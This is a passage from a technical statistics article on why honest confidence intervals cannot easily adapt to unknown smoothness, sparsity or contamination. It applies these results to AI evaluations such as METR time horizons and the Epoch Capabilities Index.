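Take any very smooth density and add a small bump at the point of interest. As the sample size $n$ grows, let the bump's height shrink like $n^{-k/(2k+1)}$ and its width like $n^{-1/(2k+1)}$. Two things then stay fixed:

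- The $k$th derivative of the bump is of the order of height divided by width to the power $k$, which does not change with $n$. A suitably scaled bump therefore stays within the declared class.
- The evidence for the bump in one observation is of the order of height squared times width, which is $1/n$. All $n$ observations together therefore carry the same limited evidence at every sample size.

So at every sample size there is a rough curve that no test can reliably tell from the smooth one, and the two curves differ at the point by an amount of order $n^{-k/(2k+1)}$. An honest interval has to account for that difference, so its expected length cannot shrink faster than this rate. If the analyst allows for a density with only $k$ derivatives, the rate applies even when the true density has infinitely many.

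The theorem gives a minimum interval length for every density whose $k$th derivative stays strictly below $M$, not only for the worst case. The minimum is larger when the derivative stays further below $M$, because that leaves more room for an added bump. A straight line leaves the most room, so the minimum is highest for the simplest curves, where an adaptive interval would need it to be lowest.

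### The between-class modulus

Cai and Low turned the two-curve argument into a general test for whether adaptation is possible. Let $\mathcal F$ be the class of all curves the analyst regards as possible, and $\mathcal F_1$ a class of simpler curves within it. Pick one curve from each such that the two are close, and see how far their estimands differ. The between-class modulus is the largest such difference:

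$$\omega_+(\varepsilon) = \sup\left\{|T(g)-T(f)| \,:\, f\in\mathcal F_1,\ g\in\mathcal F,\ \|g-f\|\le\varepsilon\right\}$$

Here $T(f)$ is the estimand for curve $f$, and $\|g-f\|$ is the square root of the integrated squared difference between the curves. With noise scaled so that each observation has variance 1, every honest 95% interval has a maximum expected length over the simple class of at least

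$$0.45\;\omega_+\left(\frac{1.645}{\sqrt n}\right)$$

The 0.45 and the 1.645 come from the two-mean problem. Cai and Low also construct intervals that come within a constant factor of this bound for a wide range of classes, so the between-class modulus determines how fast the best honest intervals shrink. To see whether adaptation is possible, we compare this modulus with the same quantity when both curves come from $\mathcal F_1$. If the two shrink at the same rate, an honest interval can be nearly as short as if the analyst had known that the curve was simple. This happens for some classes when the curve is required never to rise. If the between-class modulus shrinks more slowly, honest intervals must also shrink more slowly than they could if the analyst had known that the curve was simple.

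The answer depends heavily on the quantity being estimated. An interval for the average success rate over the full range of task lengths, unlike one for the rate at two hours, shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ without any smoothness assumption, and a smoother true curve does not make it shrink at a faster rate. This is because two curves with a small mean squared difference must also have similar averages, however rough either one is.

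However, not knowing which class is right can make the interval longer than either class would on its own. Suppose the success curve has a limited slope on one side of two hours but may be much rougher on the other, changing in proportion to the square root of the distance. An analyst who knows which side has the limited slope can use only the tasks on that side, and the interval shrinks like $n^{-1/3}$. If they don't know which side it is, the best possible rate is $n^{-1/4}$, as if the curve were rough on both sides.

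### What the rates mean for 228 tasks

The width of the best honest interval at one point shrinks at the same rate as the error of the best estimate. That rate is $n^{-1/3}$ for a curve with limited slope and $n^{-2/5}$ for one with limited curvature. With 228 tasks, and ignoring constants, these rates give 0.16 and 0.11. An analyst who can assume only a limited slope would need about 675 tasks to reach the 0.11 that limited curvature gives with 228.

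The gap grows slowly, from a factor of 1.4 at 228 tasks to almost 2 at 22,800. With samples as small as those in AI evaluation, the constants matter at least as much. In the example above, the honest intervals were 49 and 24 points long. Most of that twofold difference depends on the particular limits of 20 points on the slope and 2 points on the bend.

Not knowing how smooth the curve is affects point estimates much less than confidence intervals. *Minimax and Adaptive Inference in Nonparametric Function Estimation* (2012), a review, compares the effects. The average squared error of an estimate of the whole curve increases by at most a constant factor. The error of an estimate at a single point typically increases by a factor that grows with $\log n$. The length of an interval at a single point increases by a factor that is a power of $n$. The review concludes that smoothness classes work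 well for estimation but may be the wrong starting point for adaptive intervals.

### Why a set for the whole curve can adapt

The outlook is better if the analyst wants a confidence set for the entire success curve and measures its size by average squared error. Such a set contains every curve within a certain root-mean-square distance (the radius) of a fitted curve. To choose the radius, the analyst needs the fit's average squared error, which is a single number and easier to estimate than the curve.

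In a simplified version of the method, the analyst fits a curve to one part of the data and sets the rest aside. They divide the range of task lengths into $k$ bins and split the remaining tasks into two groups. In each bin, they use each group to measure the gap between the results and the fitted curve. Multiplying the two measurements gives an estimate of the squared gap that is correct on average, because the errors in the two groups are independent. Squaring a single measurement would give an estimate that is too large on average, because it would also square the noise.

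The noise in each product is of order $k/n$, and averaging over $k$ bins reduces it to $\sqrt k/n$. But bins can't show detail finer than their own width, and for a curve of smoothness $s$ that detail may contribute about $k^{-2s}$ to the squared error. Balancing the two gives $k = n^{2/(4s+1)}$ bins. Taking the square root of the remaining error, we get

$$\text{testing rate: } n^{-2s/(4s+1)} \qquad\qquad \text{estimation rate: } n^{-s/(2s+1)}$$

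The estimation rate is the smallest achievable error in estimating the curve itself. It comes from the same balance, but with $k/n$ in place of $\sqrt k/n$, because an estimate of the curve includes the noise from every bin. The testing rate is so named because it is also the smallest average distance at which a test can reliably detect that a curve differs from a given smooth one.

Robins and van der Vaart showed that an honest set can have a radius on the order of the larger of the estimation rate for the curve's true smoothness and the testing rate for the lowest smoothness the analyst considers possible. The testing rate for smoothness $s$ equals the estimation rate for smoothness $2s$, as we can check by putting $2s$ into the second formula. The set therefore shrinks as the true curve gets smoother, but only until the curve's smoothness reaches twice that lowest smoothness.

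If the lowest smoothness is 1 (a limited slope), the orders of magnitude for 228 tasks are:

| True smoothness | Error of a good estimate of the whole curve | Honest set for the whole curve | Honest interval at one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 1.5 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

In Robins and van der Vaart's construction, the analyst can center the confidence set on any estimate. A poor estimate makes the set larger but does not harm coverage, because the analyst measures the error independently, using the second part of the data.

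Such a set guarantees little about any particular task length. The two curves in the earlier example differ by 19 points at two hours, but their root-mean-square difference over all 16 doublings is about 5 points. A set with a radius of 11 points can contain a curve that is 40 points away from the fit across a whole doubling of task length.

### Wider ranges of smoothness

Bull and Nickl (2011), in *Adaptive Confidence Sets in L^2*, proved that an honest confidence set can adapt between a lower smoothness $r$ and a higher smoothness $s$ without excluding any curves if $s$ is at most $2r$. If $s$ is greater than $2r$, the analyst has to exclude the curves that lie close to the smoother class without belonging to it. An example of this second case is a set that is honest for curves with limited slope but shrinks at the full rate for curves with three derivatives. The smallest sufficient exclusion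 margin is of the order of the testing rate $n^{-2r/(4r+1)}$.

This is because an honest adaptive set could also be used to test whether the curve is smooth. The analyst would declare the curve rough whenever the set is large or contains no smooth curve. If the true curve is smooth, the set will usually be small and contain it, so the test gives the right answer. If the true curve is rough and its distance from every smooth curve exceeds the set's small size, a small set that contains the true curve cannot also contain a smooth one, so the test is again correct. With $s$ above $2r$, this test would detect departures from smoothness smaller than the testing rate, which is impossible.

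As the number of tasks grows, the excluded region shrinks, and any particular curve eventually falls outside it. Bull and Nickl therefore also obtain a confidence set with pointwise coverage for every curve in the class, if the analyst declares a limit on the size of the derivatives. They don't recommend it for inference, since pointwise coverage may not hold at the actual sample size. With 228 tasks and a limited slope, the excluded margin is of order 0.11. Nobody can check from the data whether the true curve lies within that margin, because tests can't detect the curves there.

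### Pass-or-fail results at irregular task lengths

Much of this theory assumes normal noise or a known distribution of test points. AI evaluations produce passes and failures, and their task lengths depend on which tasks the suite's designers collected. *Adaptive Confidence Sets for Binary Regression Without Design Smoothness* (Aronow and Lopatto, August 2026) proves that the twofold rule still holds under these conditions.

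The analyst wants to know the error in the fitted curve, but the data give that error multiplied by the density of tasks, so errors show up strongly where the suite has many tasks and weakly where it has few. Mukherjee and Sen earlier dealt with this by estimating the density and dividing by it, but their proof required the density to be more than twice as smooth as the smoothest success curve under consideration. They left open whether this requirement was necessary.

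Aronow and Lopatto assume only that the density lies between two known positive limits, $c$ and $C$, so it may jump or oscillate at any scale within them. Because the density is at least $c$, multiplying the error by it can shrink the coarse part only by a limited factor, and the assumed smoothness bounds the remaining fine detail. The analyst can therefore bound the error without estimating the density. When the range of smoothness is at most twofold, this gives an honest confidence set of the best possible order for all curves in the class.

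For a wider range of smoothness, the analyst builds a set for each doubling of smoothness, tests each level against the next smoother one, and reports the set for the first level at which the test rejects the smoother class. As in Bull and Nickl's result, the reported set is honest only if the true curve is not too close to a smoother class. If success depends on $d$ task features instead of task length alone, the required margin is $n^{-2s/(4s+d)}$. With a limited slope and 228 tasks, it rises from 0.11 for one feature to 0.16 for two and 0.21 for three.

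The upper-bound part of the proof also covers scores between 0 and 1, so it applies to partial credit and to the average of repeated attempts at a task. The remaining conditions are harder to meet. The observations have to be independent, which those from METR's task families are not, and the analyst has to know $c$, $C$ and a limit on the curve's roughness. The method also gives a larger radius when the tasks are unevenly spread, because part of the squared radius is an allowance for fine detail multiplied by $1 + 2C^2/c^2$. This factor is 3 for an even spread, but 129 if some lengths have a quarter of the average density and others have twice the average. A different construction might have better constants, but none would work for a range of lengths with no tasks, because the curve there could take any shape the class permits.

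### Bands that must hold at every point

A confidence band gives an interval at every task length and counts as correct only if it contains the whole curve. Hoffmann and Nickl (2011), in *On Adaptive Inference and Confidence Bands*, found that adapting a band between any two levels of smoothness, even levels within a factor of two, requires excluding rough curves that stay close to the smoother class at every point.

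The necessary margin is of order $(\log n/n)^{r/(2r+1)}$, where $r$ is the lower smoothness. This is the same as the best possible estimation error at that smoothness when we measure error by the largest gap at any point. The twofold range arises under average squared error because the testing rate there is well below the estimation rate. The two rates coincide when we use the largest gap, because a narrow dip creates a large gap while affecting few results, so detecting it takes no less data than estimating it.

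*Honest and adaptive confidence sets in L_p* (Carpentier, 2013) covers the cases between these two by averaging the $p$th power of the error instead of its square. The testing rate becomes $n^{-r/(2r+1-1/p)}$. Comparing this with the estimation rate shows that a confidence set can adapt without extra assumptions as long as the higher smoothness is at most $p/(p-1)$ times the lower. That ratio is 2 for squared error and 1.33 for the fourth power, and it approaches 1 as $p$ grows and the largest errors dominate the average.

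Hoffmann and Nickl think it may be reasonable to exclude the troublesome curves, since smoothness classes are themselves only a modelling device and nobody could identify the smoothness of these curves from data. They also show that these curves have vanishing probability under some natural Bayesian priors, and that their condition excludes fewer curves than an earlier one based on self-similarity, which requires a curve to look about equally rough at coarse and fine scales. They still describe the choice to use adaptive methods for inference as a philosophical one. An AI system's success curve could plausibly drop suddenly, for example if the system loses track of its work on tasks beyond a certain length.

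### Which case a time horizon resembles

A time horizon depends on the success curve near the point where the curve crosses 50%. Its confidence interval therefore does not become shorter when the true curve is smooth, as with other single-point intervals.

In the earlier example, the steady curve has a 50% time horizon of two hours, and the other curve has one of about 62 minutes. The two-mean argument applies to the horizon as it did to the success rate, so a 95% interval that is honest for both curves must contain both horizons at least 45% of the time, whichever curve is true. Assuming that longer tasks are never easier would not rule out either curve, because neither rises with task length.

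Dividing an error in the success rate by the slope gives roughly the error in the horizon, measured in doublings. A slope of 10 points per doubling at the 50% level corresponds to $\beta \approx 0.58$ in METR's formula. At that slope, the honest interval for the class with slopes up to 20 points per doubling, plus or minus 24 points, corresponds to about 2.4 doublings, or a factor of 5 in either direction. Under the stronger assumption about the bend, the interval of plus or minus 12 points corresponds to 1.2 doublings, or a factor of 2.3. We treat the 228 tasks as independent in both calculations, and correlated task families would make both intervals wider.

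## Does it help if only a few factors matter?

So far, we have assumed that an AI system's success depends only on task length. Tasks differ in many other ways, and an analyst could easily list 50 features for METR's 228 tasks. If only three or four of those features affect success, there are far fewer effects to estimate. This sparsity makes estimates much more accurate, even when nobody knows which features matter, but it helps less with honest intervals.

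### A regression on many task features

Let $y_i$ be 1 if the system solves task $i$ and 0 if it fails. Let $x_{ij}$ be the value of feature $j$ for that task, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The analyst fits

$$y_i = \mu + \sum_{j=1}^{p}\beta_j x_{ij} + \varepsilon_i$$

The coefficient $\beta_j$ is the change in success rate associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in feature $j$ when the other features stay fixed. At most $k$ of the $p$ coefficients are nonzero. A linear formula is a simplification for pass-or-fail results, and *Statistical Inference and Large-scale Multiple Testing for High-dimensional Regression Models* (Cai, Guo and Xia, 2023) also covers logistic regression. At success rates near 50%, the noise $\varepsilon_i$ has a standard deviation $\sigma$ of about 0.5.

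With 50 features and 228 tasks, an analyst who wants one coefficient does not need to assume sparsity. Ordinary least squares on all 50 features gives an interval that is valid whatever $k$ is. If the features are uncorrelated, the standard error is about 3.8 percentage points, modestly larger than the 3.3 for an analyst who knew that only this feature mattered.

The estimation error rises steeply as the number of candidate features approaches the number of tasks, which can happen quickly. Suppose the analyst suspects that messy instructions hurt more on long tasks and adds a product term for every pair of features. The number of candidates grows from 50 to 1,275, and least squares no longer has a unique solution.

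### The lasso and its correction

The lasso, which appeared earlier as a way of selecting factors, still works with 1,275 candidates. It minimizes

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(y_i-\mu-\sum_{j}\beta_j x_{ij}\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_{j}|\beta_j|$$

The penalty $\lambda$ has to be large enough to remove features that appear to matter only by chance. With 50 irrelevant features and 228 tasks, the strongest chance association with success is around $\sigma\sqrt{2\log p/n}$, or 9 points, so $\lambda$ has to be about that size.

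This is good for estimating the whole list of coefficients but bad for an interval around any one of them. When features are uncorrelated, the lasso moves each least-squares coefficient towards zero by $\lambda$. Its estimate is about 6 points for a true effect of 15, and usually zero for a true effect of 5. An interval of plus or minus 6.5 points around the estimate of 6 does not contain the true value of 15.

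The debiased lasso, an idea that Zhang and Zhang introduced, corrects one coefficient at a time:

1. The analyst fits the lasso and computes the residuals $y_i-\hat y_i$, the part of each result that the fit does not explain.
2. They look for a weighted combination of features, $u^\top x_i$, that tracks feature $j$ but is almost uncorrelated with every other feature. Among the combinations whose remaining correlations are below a tolerance of order $\sqrt{\log p/n}$, they take the one with the smallest variance.
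3. They measure how strongly the residuals still go with this combination, and add the result to the lasso estimate:

$$\hat\beta_j^{\text{deb}}=\hat\beta_j+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(u^\top x_i)(y_i-\hat y_i)$$

In the 15-point example, the residuals still contain the missing 9 points, and the third step adds them back. If the analyst can set the tolerance to zero, as with 50 features and 228 tasks, the procedure reduces to least squares.

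The remaining error is ordinary noise of order $\sigma/\sqrt n$ plus a leftover bias, which arises because $u^\top x_i$ is still slightly correlated with features whose coefficients the lasso misestimated. Cai and colleagues bound this bias by the tolerance multiplied by the lasso's total absolute error. That error is of order $\sigma k\sqrt{\log p/n}$, so the bound is of order $\sigma k\log p/n$. The usual interval around the corrected estimate leaves out this bias, which is safe only if $k$ is well below $\sqrt n/\log p$.

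For 228 tasks and 50 features, $\sqrt n/\log p$ is $15.1/3.9$, or about 4. With 1,275 candidate features, the ratio falls to about 2. If each task family also succeeds or fails as a whole, the suite counts as only 79 independent tasks, and the ratio is close to 1. These figures leave out constants, so they show only that the safe number of active features is a few at most.

### What an unknown k costs

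Cai and Guo (2015), in *Confidence Intervals for High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, proved that this boundary is a property of the problem and not a weakness of the debiased lasso. If the analyst knows $k$, the shortest honest interval for one coefficient has an expected length of order

$$\sigma\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt n}+\frac{k\log p}{n}\right)$$

for $k$ up to about $n/\log p$, provided $k$ also stays below roughly $\sqrt p$. They reach this length with a bias-aware interval, which is centred on the debiased estimate and widened by the largest bias that $k$ active features could cause. The guaranteed bias allowance in their construction contains a factor of 7,000, so nobody should use it on 228 tasks.

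When $k$ is below $\sqrt n/\log p$, the first term dominates, so the best length is the same for every such $k$ and the analyst does not need to know $k$. Above the boundary, an interval that is honest for up to $k$ active features must be as long as $k$ features require, even if far fewer are active. With 1,275 candidates, the expression in brackets is 0.10 for one active feature and 0.38 for ten. An analyst who cannot rule out ten therefore needs an interval almost four times as long as one that allows for only one active feature, constants aside.

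The cause is omitted features, as in the earlier example of task length and messy instructions. Suppose the analyst wants the coefficient for messy instructions, and ten other features each have a correlation of 0.18 with messiness and change the success rate by 9 points. Both figures are of order $\sqrt{\log p/n}$, about as large as the strongest chance associations among 1,275 candidates, so the data can't reliably identify the ten. If the analyst leaves them out, each one shifts the coefficient for messiness by $0.18\times 9=1.6$ points. Shifts in the same direction would add up to 16 points, more than twice the usual margin of 6.5. Cai and Guo's proof uses cases of this kind, though with weaker correlations.

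A minimax result concerns only the worst case in a class, which may be rare in practice. Cai and Guo prove a stronger theorem that covers simple cases too. Suppose the features are uncorrelated and clearly fewer than $k$ of them are active. Then, whatever the values of the coefficients, an interval that is honest for up to $k$ active features must have an expected length of the order given above. This holds even when no feature matters. Low found the same pattern for smooth densities.

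This settles the objection as far as length is concerned. Coverage must still hold in the worst case. An analyst may reasonably believe that ten faint effects and ten faint correlations seldom line up, but this is an extra assumption that the data can't support, because the features are too weak to detect.

### Other estimands, and features assigned at random

Sparsity helps least when the estimand involves every coefficient. For example, the sum $\sum_j\beta_j$ is the change in success rate when tasks are one standard deviation higher on every feature. Someone might use it to predict how a system would perform on real work that is harder than the test suite in every respect.

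The shortest honest interval for the sum of the coefficients has length of order $\sigma k\sqrt{\log p/n}$. This depends on $k$ even when $k$ is tiny, so the analyst can never ignore it. With 50 features, this expression is about 6.5 points per active feature, so an analyst who allows for four active features needs an interval on the order of 26 points even if only one matters. Debiasing doesn't help, because correcting every coefficient adds too much noise. Least squares works well for one coefficient, but its standard error for the sum of all 50 is about 27 points.

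Cai and Guo report that Nickl and van de Geer proved that confidence sets for the whole list of coefficients cannot fully adapt to sparsity. When there are more candidates than tasks and the noise level is known, an analyst can use fresh tasks to estimate the squared error of a lasso fit, but only to within order $1/\sqrt n$, as with a set for a whole success curve. The radius of the set therefore stays near $n^{-1/4}$, or 0.26 noise standard deviations for 228 tasks, however few features matter. The lasso's own error is larger than this when $k$ exceeds $\sqrt n/\log p$. So the set adapts above this boundary, where the interval for a single coefficient cannot, but not below it.

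Knowing the covariance of the features and the noise level helps an analyst a lot. Cai and Guo show that when the features are uncorrelated, an honest interval for one coefficient can have length of order $\sigma/\sqrt n$ for every $k$ up to about $n/\log p$, even if the analyst doesn't know $k$. They fit the lasso to half the tasks and correct the coefficient with the other half. Omitted features now add noise but no bias, because the analyst knows they are uncorrelated with the feature of interest. For the sum of all coefficients, the best length for a known $k$ stays the same and adapting to an unknown $k$ remains impossible, although not knowing $k$ now lengthens the interval by less.

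Evaluators can sometimes create this situation. If they toss a coin to decide whether each task gets clear or messy instructions, they know that messiness is unrelated to the other features. They can't do this with features such as a task's subject, which come with the task.

### One capability score from many benchmarks

The same difficulty arises with the hidden abilities of AI systems. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, gives each system a single capability score. Epoch AI's *Methodology* states the formula for system $m$ on benchmark $b$:

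$$\text{expected score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

$C_m$ is the system's capability and $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. The slope $\alpha_b$ sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty. METR's success curve has the same shape but uses human task time in place of estimated difficulty. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of about 145, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A system with a capability of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI.

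This is an item-response model, a type of model from educational testing, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions. Epoch AI estimates all capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. Systems that never took the same benchmark can be compared through others that link them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the founding paper, used 1,324 scores from 179 systems on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index now draws on 41 benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

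Ho and colleagues write that a single number cannot cleanly capture capability, but that they chose one for simplicity. A model with $K$ abilities replaces $\alpha_bC_m$ with a weighted sum $\sum_{r=1}^{K}a_{br}C_{mr}$, so a coding benchmark can have a large weight on one ability and a vision benchmark on another. Factor analysis is a linear version of the same idea, in which each score is a weighted sum of $K$ hidden factors plus a part specific to that benchmark.

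### How many dimensions are there?

Analysts usually choose $K$ from the eigenvalues of the table of correlations between benchmarks. Each eigenvalue is the amount of variation along one direction, scaled so that each benchmark contributes 1 to the total. Parallel analysis keeps a factor if its eigenvalue exceeds the 95th percentile for random data of the same size.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied parallel analysis to 96 configurations of AI systems with scores on the same 12 benchmarks. The first eigenvalue was 9.53, or 79% of the total, well above its threshold of 1.79. The second was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57, so parallel analysis keeps one factor. BIC, the rule mentioned earlier, selects four factors.

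The single-factor result is weaker evidence than it looks. All the eigenvalues add up to 12, so only 2.47 remains after the first. The second factor would have needed 64% of that to pass the threshold. Its eigenvalue is already about four times the average of the eleven after the first. An ability that affects only one or two benchmarks has almost no chance of passing such a test, even if it matters a great deal for those benchmarks.

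Zhu also hid one benchmark at a time and predicted it from the other eleven. For four benchmarks of economically useful work, a plain average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation and three factors explained 81%. The gain was larger with four or five factors, but it appeared only with linear methods. Two methods based on decision trees did worse with three factors than with the average.

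Other studies also differ in how many factors they find. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds one factor that explains 75% of the variance. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed parts of a single benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, and parallel analysis suggested five factors. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) finds eight, and an earlier study by Burnell and colleagues found three.

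| Study | AI systems | Tests | How $K$ was chosen | $K$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | BIC | 4 |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Factor analysis | 3 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Parallel analysis | 5 |
| *From Benchmarks to Skills* | 60 | 44 | Eigenvalues above 1, and total variance explained | 8 |

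The disagreement comes partly from the rules and the sample sizes. With 60 systems and 44 tests, even random data would produce many eigenvalues above 1. With 4,395 systems and 19 tests, the largest eigenvalue expected from random data falls to about 1.1, so smaller factors can pass. But the leaderboard Kearns used covers only 64 distinct architectures, and parallel analysis treats near-copies of a system as independent.

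*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) shows the same ambiguity within one data set. One factor explains almost 70% of the variance, parallel analysis allows up to three, and the number of factors that predicts best varies from case to case. Together, the studies support one large dimension and some smaller ones, but nobody has established how many.

It is also unclear whether the large dimension is an ability. Kearns argues that it often stands in for the size of a system, and in Zhu's data it closely tracks release date. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two explanations that fit the scores about equally well. Either one ability drives performance on all the benchmarks, or developers work on many unrelated abilities and all of them improve together. Under the second explanation, a developer who trained for only one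 ability could produce a system that breaks the pattern. The second component in that analysis, which is borderline in size, separates out systems that are good at acting on a computer but weaker at vision and mathematics. The five systems that score highest on it are all Claude systems.

### What the published intervals leave out

Epoch AI reports a 90% interval for each system's score. The interval reflects uncertainty about capabilities, difficulties, slopes and noise, but it assumes $K=1$. The original error bars from Ho and colleagues were a sensitivity check that also assumed $K=1$. They showed how far a score could move before the fit became 5% worse. Zhu's intervals for the gain in prediction also hold the number of factors fixed, though Zhu reports the gain separately for each number from two to five.

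If there is more than one ability, the index's intervals are probably too narrow. The statistical model treats a system's departures from its expected scores as independent across benchmarks. When a system is unusually good at coding, its high scores on five coding benchmarks have a common cause, but the model treats them as five separate signs of general capability. Shared abilities therefore cause the same problem as task families.

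The choice of what to estimate also matters. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the example of a system that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall. According to Epoch AI, 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index began, so a narrow interval around 155 would mislead someone who cares about mathematics. Separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity reduce this problem. Their intervals come partly from redrawing each system's benchmark results within the domain, with replacement. A system needs only two benchmarks to get a score in mathematics or software engineering, and with only two, half of all redraws contain the same benchmark twice.

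Refitting the index with several values of $K$ would show some of the missing uncertainty, but it would not reveal an ability that none of the benchmarks measure. For example, the general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI had to add 34 to produce a cybersecurity score.

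## What if an unknown share of the test results is corrupted?

Analysts calculate the capability index and the time horizon as if every test result were a genuine measurement. But leaked answers, wrong answer keys and faulty scoring programs corrupt some share of the results. Analysts rarely know this contamination share and can't estimate it from the scores.

### Huber's model and a 70% score

The standard description of this problem is Huber's contamination model, which the statistician Peter Huber proposed in 1964. Each result comes from the intended distribution $P_\theta$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and otherwise from some other distribution $Q$:

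$$P = (1-\varepsilon)P_\theta + \varepsilon Q$$

Here $\theta$ is the estimand and $\varepsilon$ is the contamination share. $Q$ can be anything at all.

Suppose a system passes 70% of a benchmark's items, and the analyst knows only that at most 10% of the items are corrupted. If the system always passes the corrupted items, perhaps because the answers leaked, then $0.70 = 0.9\,\theta + 0.1$ and the true pass rate is about 67%. If it always fails them, then $0.70 = 0.9\,\theta$ and the true rate is about 78%. Every value in between also fits. Adding items would make the 70% estimate more precise but would not narrow the range from 67% to 78%.

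Horowitz and Manski (1992), in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, derived the general formula. For a pass rate $q$ and an upper bound $\lambda$ on the contamination share, the true rate lies in

$$\left[\frac{q-\lambda}{1-\lambda},\ \frac{q}{1-\lambda}\right]$$

cut off at 0 and 1, and no method can narrow this range without further information.

The formula assumes that corruption is unrelated to whether the system could have solved the item, which is doubtful for benchmarks. If the system couldn't have solved any of the leaked tenth of the items, its true rate is 60%. Horowitz and Manski show that without this assumption, the range widens to $[q-\lambda,\ q+\lambda]$.

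| Pass rate | Upper bound on corrupted share | True rate if corruption is unrelated to the item | True rate if it may depend on the item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5% | 68–74% | 65–75% |
| 70% | 10% | 67–78% | 60–80% |
| 70% | 30% | 57–100% | 40–100% |
| 2% | 10% | 0–2.2% | 0–12% |

Cho, Luo and Gao (2025), in *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion*, reduce the difficulty to one identity. Write $\text{Bernoulli}(p)$ for a single result that is a pass with probability $p$. Then

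$$\text{Bernoulli}(0.1) = 0.9\,\text{Bernoulli}(0) + 0.1\,\text{Bernoulli}(1)$$

If a tenth of a benchmark's items pass automatically, a system that never succeeds produces exactly the same data as one that succeeds 10% of the time on a sound benchmark. The data provide no evidence about which case is true, whereas they provided limited evidence about whether the success curve was smooth or rough. An analyst who can't rule out 10% corruption therefore needs an interval at least 10 percentage points wide, even if every item is in fact sound.

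### Why the cost remains when the data are clean

For measurements with normal noise, such as finely graded scores, the situation is slightly better. Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, study the mean of a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. They compare the best interval for a known contamination share with the best one when the analyst knows only that the share is at most 5%:

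$$\text{known: } \frac{1}{\sqrt n}+\varepsilon \qquad\qquad \text{unknown: } \frac{1}{\sqrt{\log n}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}$$

Both expressions omit constants. Even with clean data ($\varepsilon = 0$), the interval used when the corrupted share is unknown shrinks only like $1/\sqrt{\log n}$, so halving its width requires raising the number of observations to the fourth power.

Suppose a million clean observations come from a standard normal distribution, which has a mean of 0. The ordinary 95% interval is about plus or minus 0.002. Now suppose instead that the true mean is 0.01 and that 5% of the observations come from a contaminating distribution that pulls the average back to 0. Contamination can add observations but not remove them, so there would still be slightly too many very large values. This excess starts only above about 5.1, where a standard normal distribution puts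 one observation in seven million, so a million observations will almost certainly not reveal it. An honest interval therefore has to include 0.01, which is five times as far from 0 as the ends of the ordinary interval, even when the data are clean.

The evidence against contamination comes entirely from these extreme values, so the shape of the distribution matters. Laplace noise has heavier tails than normal noise, and a mean of 0.05 with 5% contamination can produce exactly the same distribution of results as a mean of 0 without contamination, so the interval never shrinks below a fixed length, however large the sample. The same happens with normal noise if corruption can remove observations as well as add them.

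Estimation is much easier. Luo and Gao note that the sample median has an error of order $1/\sqrt n + \varepsilon$, the best possible, and an analyst can compute it without knowing $\varepsilon$. As with smoothness, the analyst can get a good estimate but can't tell how accurate it is.

A tighter upper bound on the contamination share helps. For a bound $\lambda$ and clean data, the best length is of order

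$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}+\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{\log(n\lambda^2+e)}}$$

With $\lambda = 5\%$ and 228 observations, this is 0.11, compared with 0.07 for an analyst who knows that the data are clean. With 22,800 observations, it is 0.031 compared with 0.007, so the ratio between the two grows with the sample size. They differ by at most a constant factor if $\lambda$ is no larger than about $1/\sqrt n$.

### Rates near 0 or 1, and repeated attempts

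Under Huber's model, pass-or-fail results can still give a short interval when nearly all of them agree. Suppose a system fails all 228 tasks. If all the results are known to be clean, the 95% upper limit on its true success rate is 1.3%. If up to 10% of them may be corrupted, at least 90% are still clean, and the limit rises only to 1.45%. Cho and colleagues show that in general the interval's length is at most of the order of the distance from the true rate to 0 or 1, plus $1/n + \varepsilon$.

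This exception holds only if corruption is unrelated to the result. If a faulty scoring program records successes as failures, the true success rate could be above 10% even with 228 recorded failures. In tests of harmful behaviour, this is more worrying than unrelated corruption, because a "success" is a harmful act that the scorer may overlook.

Repeated attempts at each item also help, because the pattern of passes across items can distinguish between explanations that give the same average score. In the 70% example, suppose the system makes eight attempts at each of 228 items. If every item is sound and has a success rate of 70%, the system should pass all eight attempts on about 13 items. If the true rate is 67% and a tenth of the items have leaked and always pass, it should do so on about 31.

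For $m$ attempts per item, Cho and colleagues find that the best interval length at a middling success rate is of order $L/\sqrt m + 1/m$, where $L$ is the length given above for a normal mean with an unknown contamination share. With 228 clean items and a 70% success rate, their more detailed formula gives lengths of 0.30 for one attempt, 0.19 for eight and 0.03 for a hundred, ignoring constant factors. The result assumes that all clean items have the same success rate. Real test suites mix easy and hard tasks, so eight passes out of eight may mean that a task was easy rather than corrupted. The result therefore suits a set of variants of one task better than a suite like METR's.

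### Many abilities, and corruption that comes before the noise

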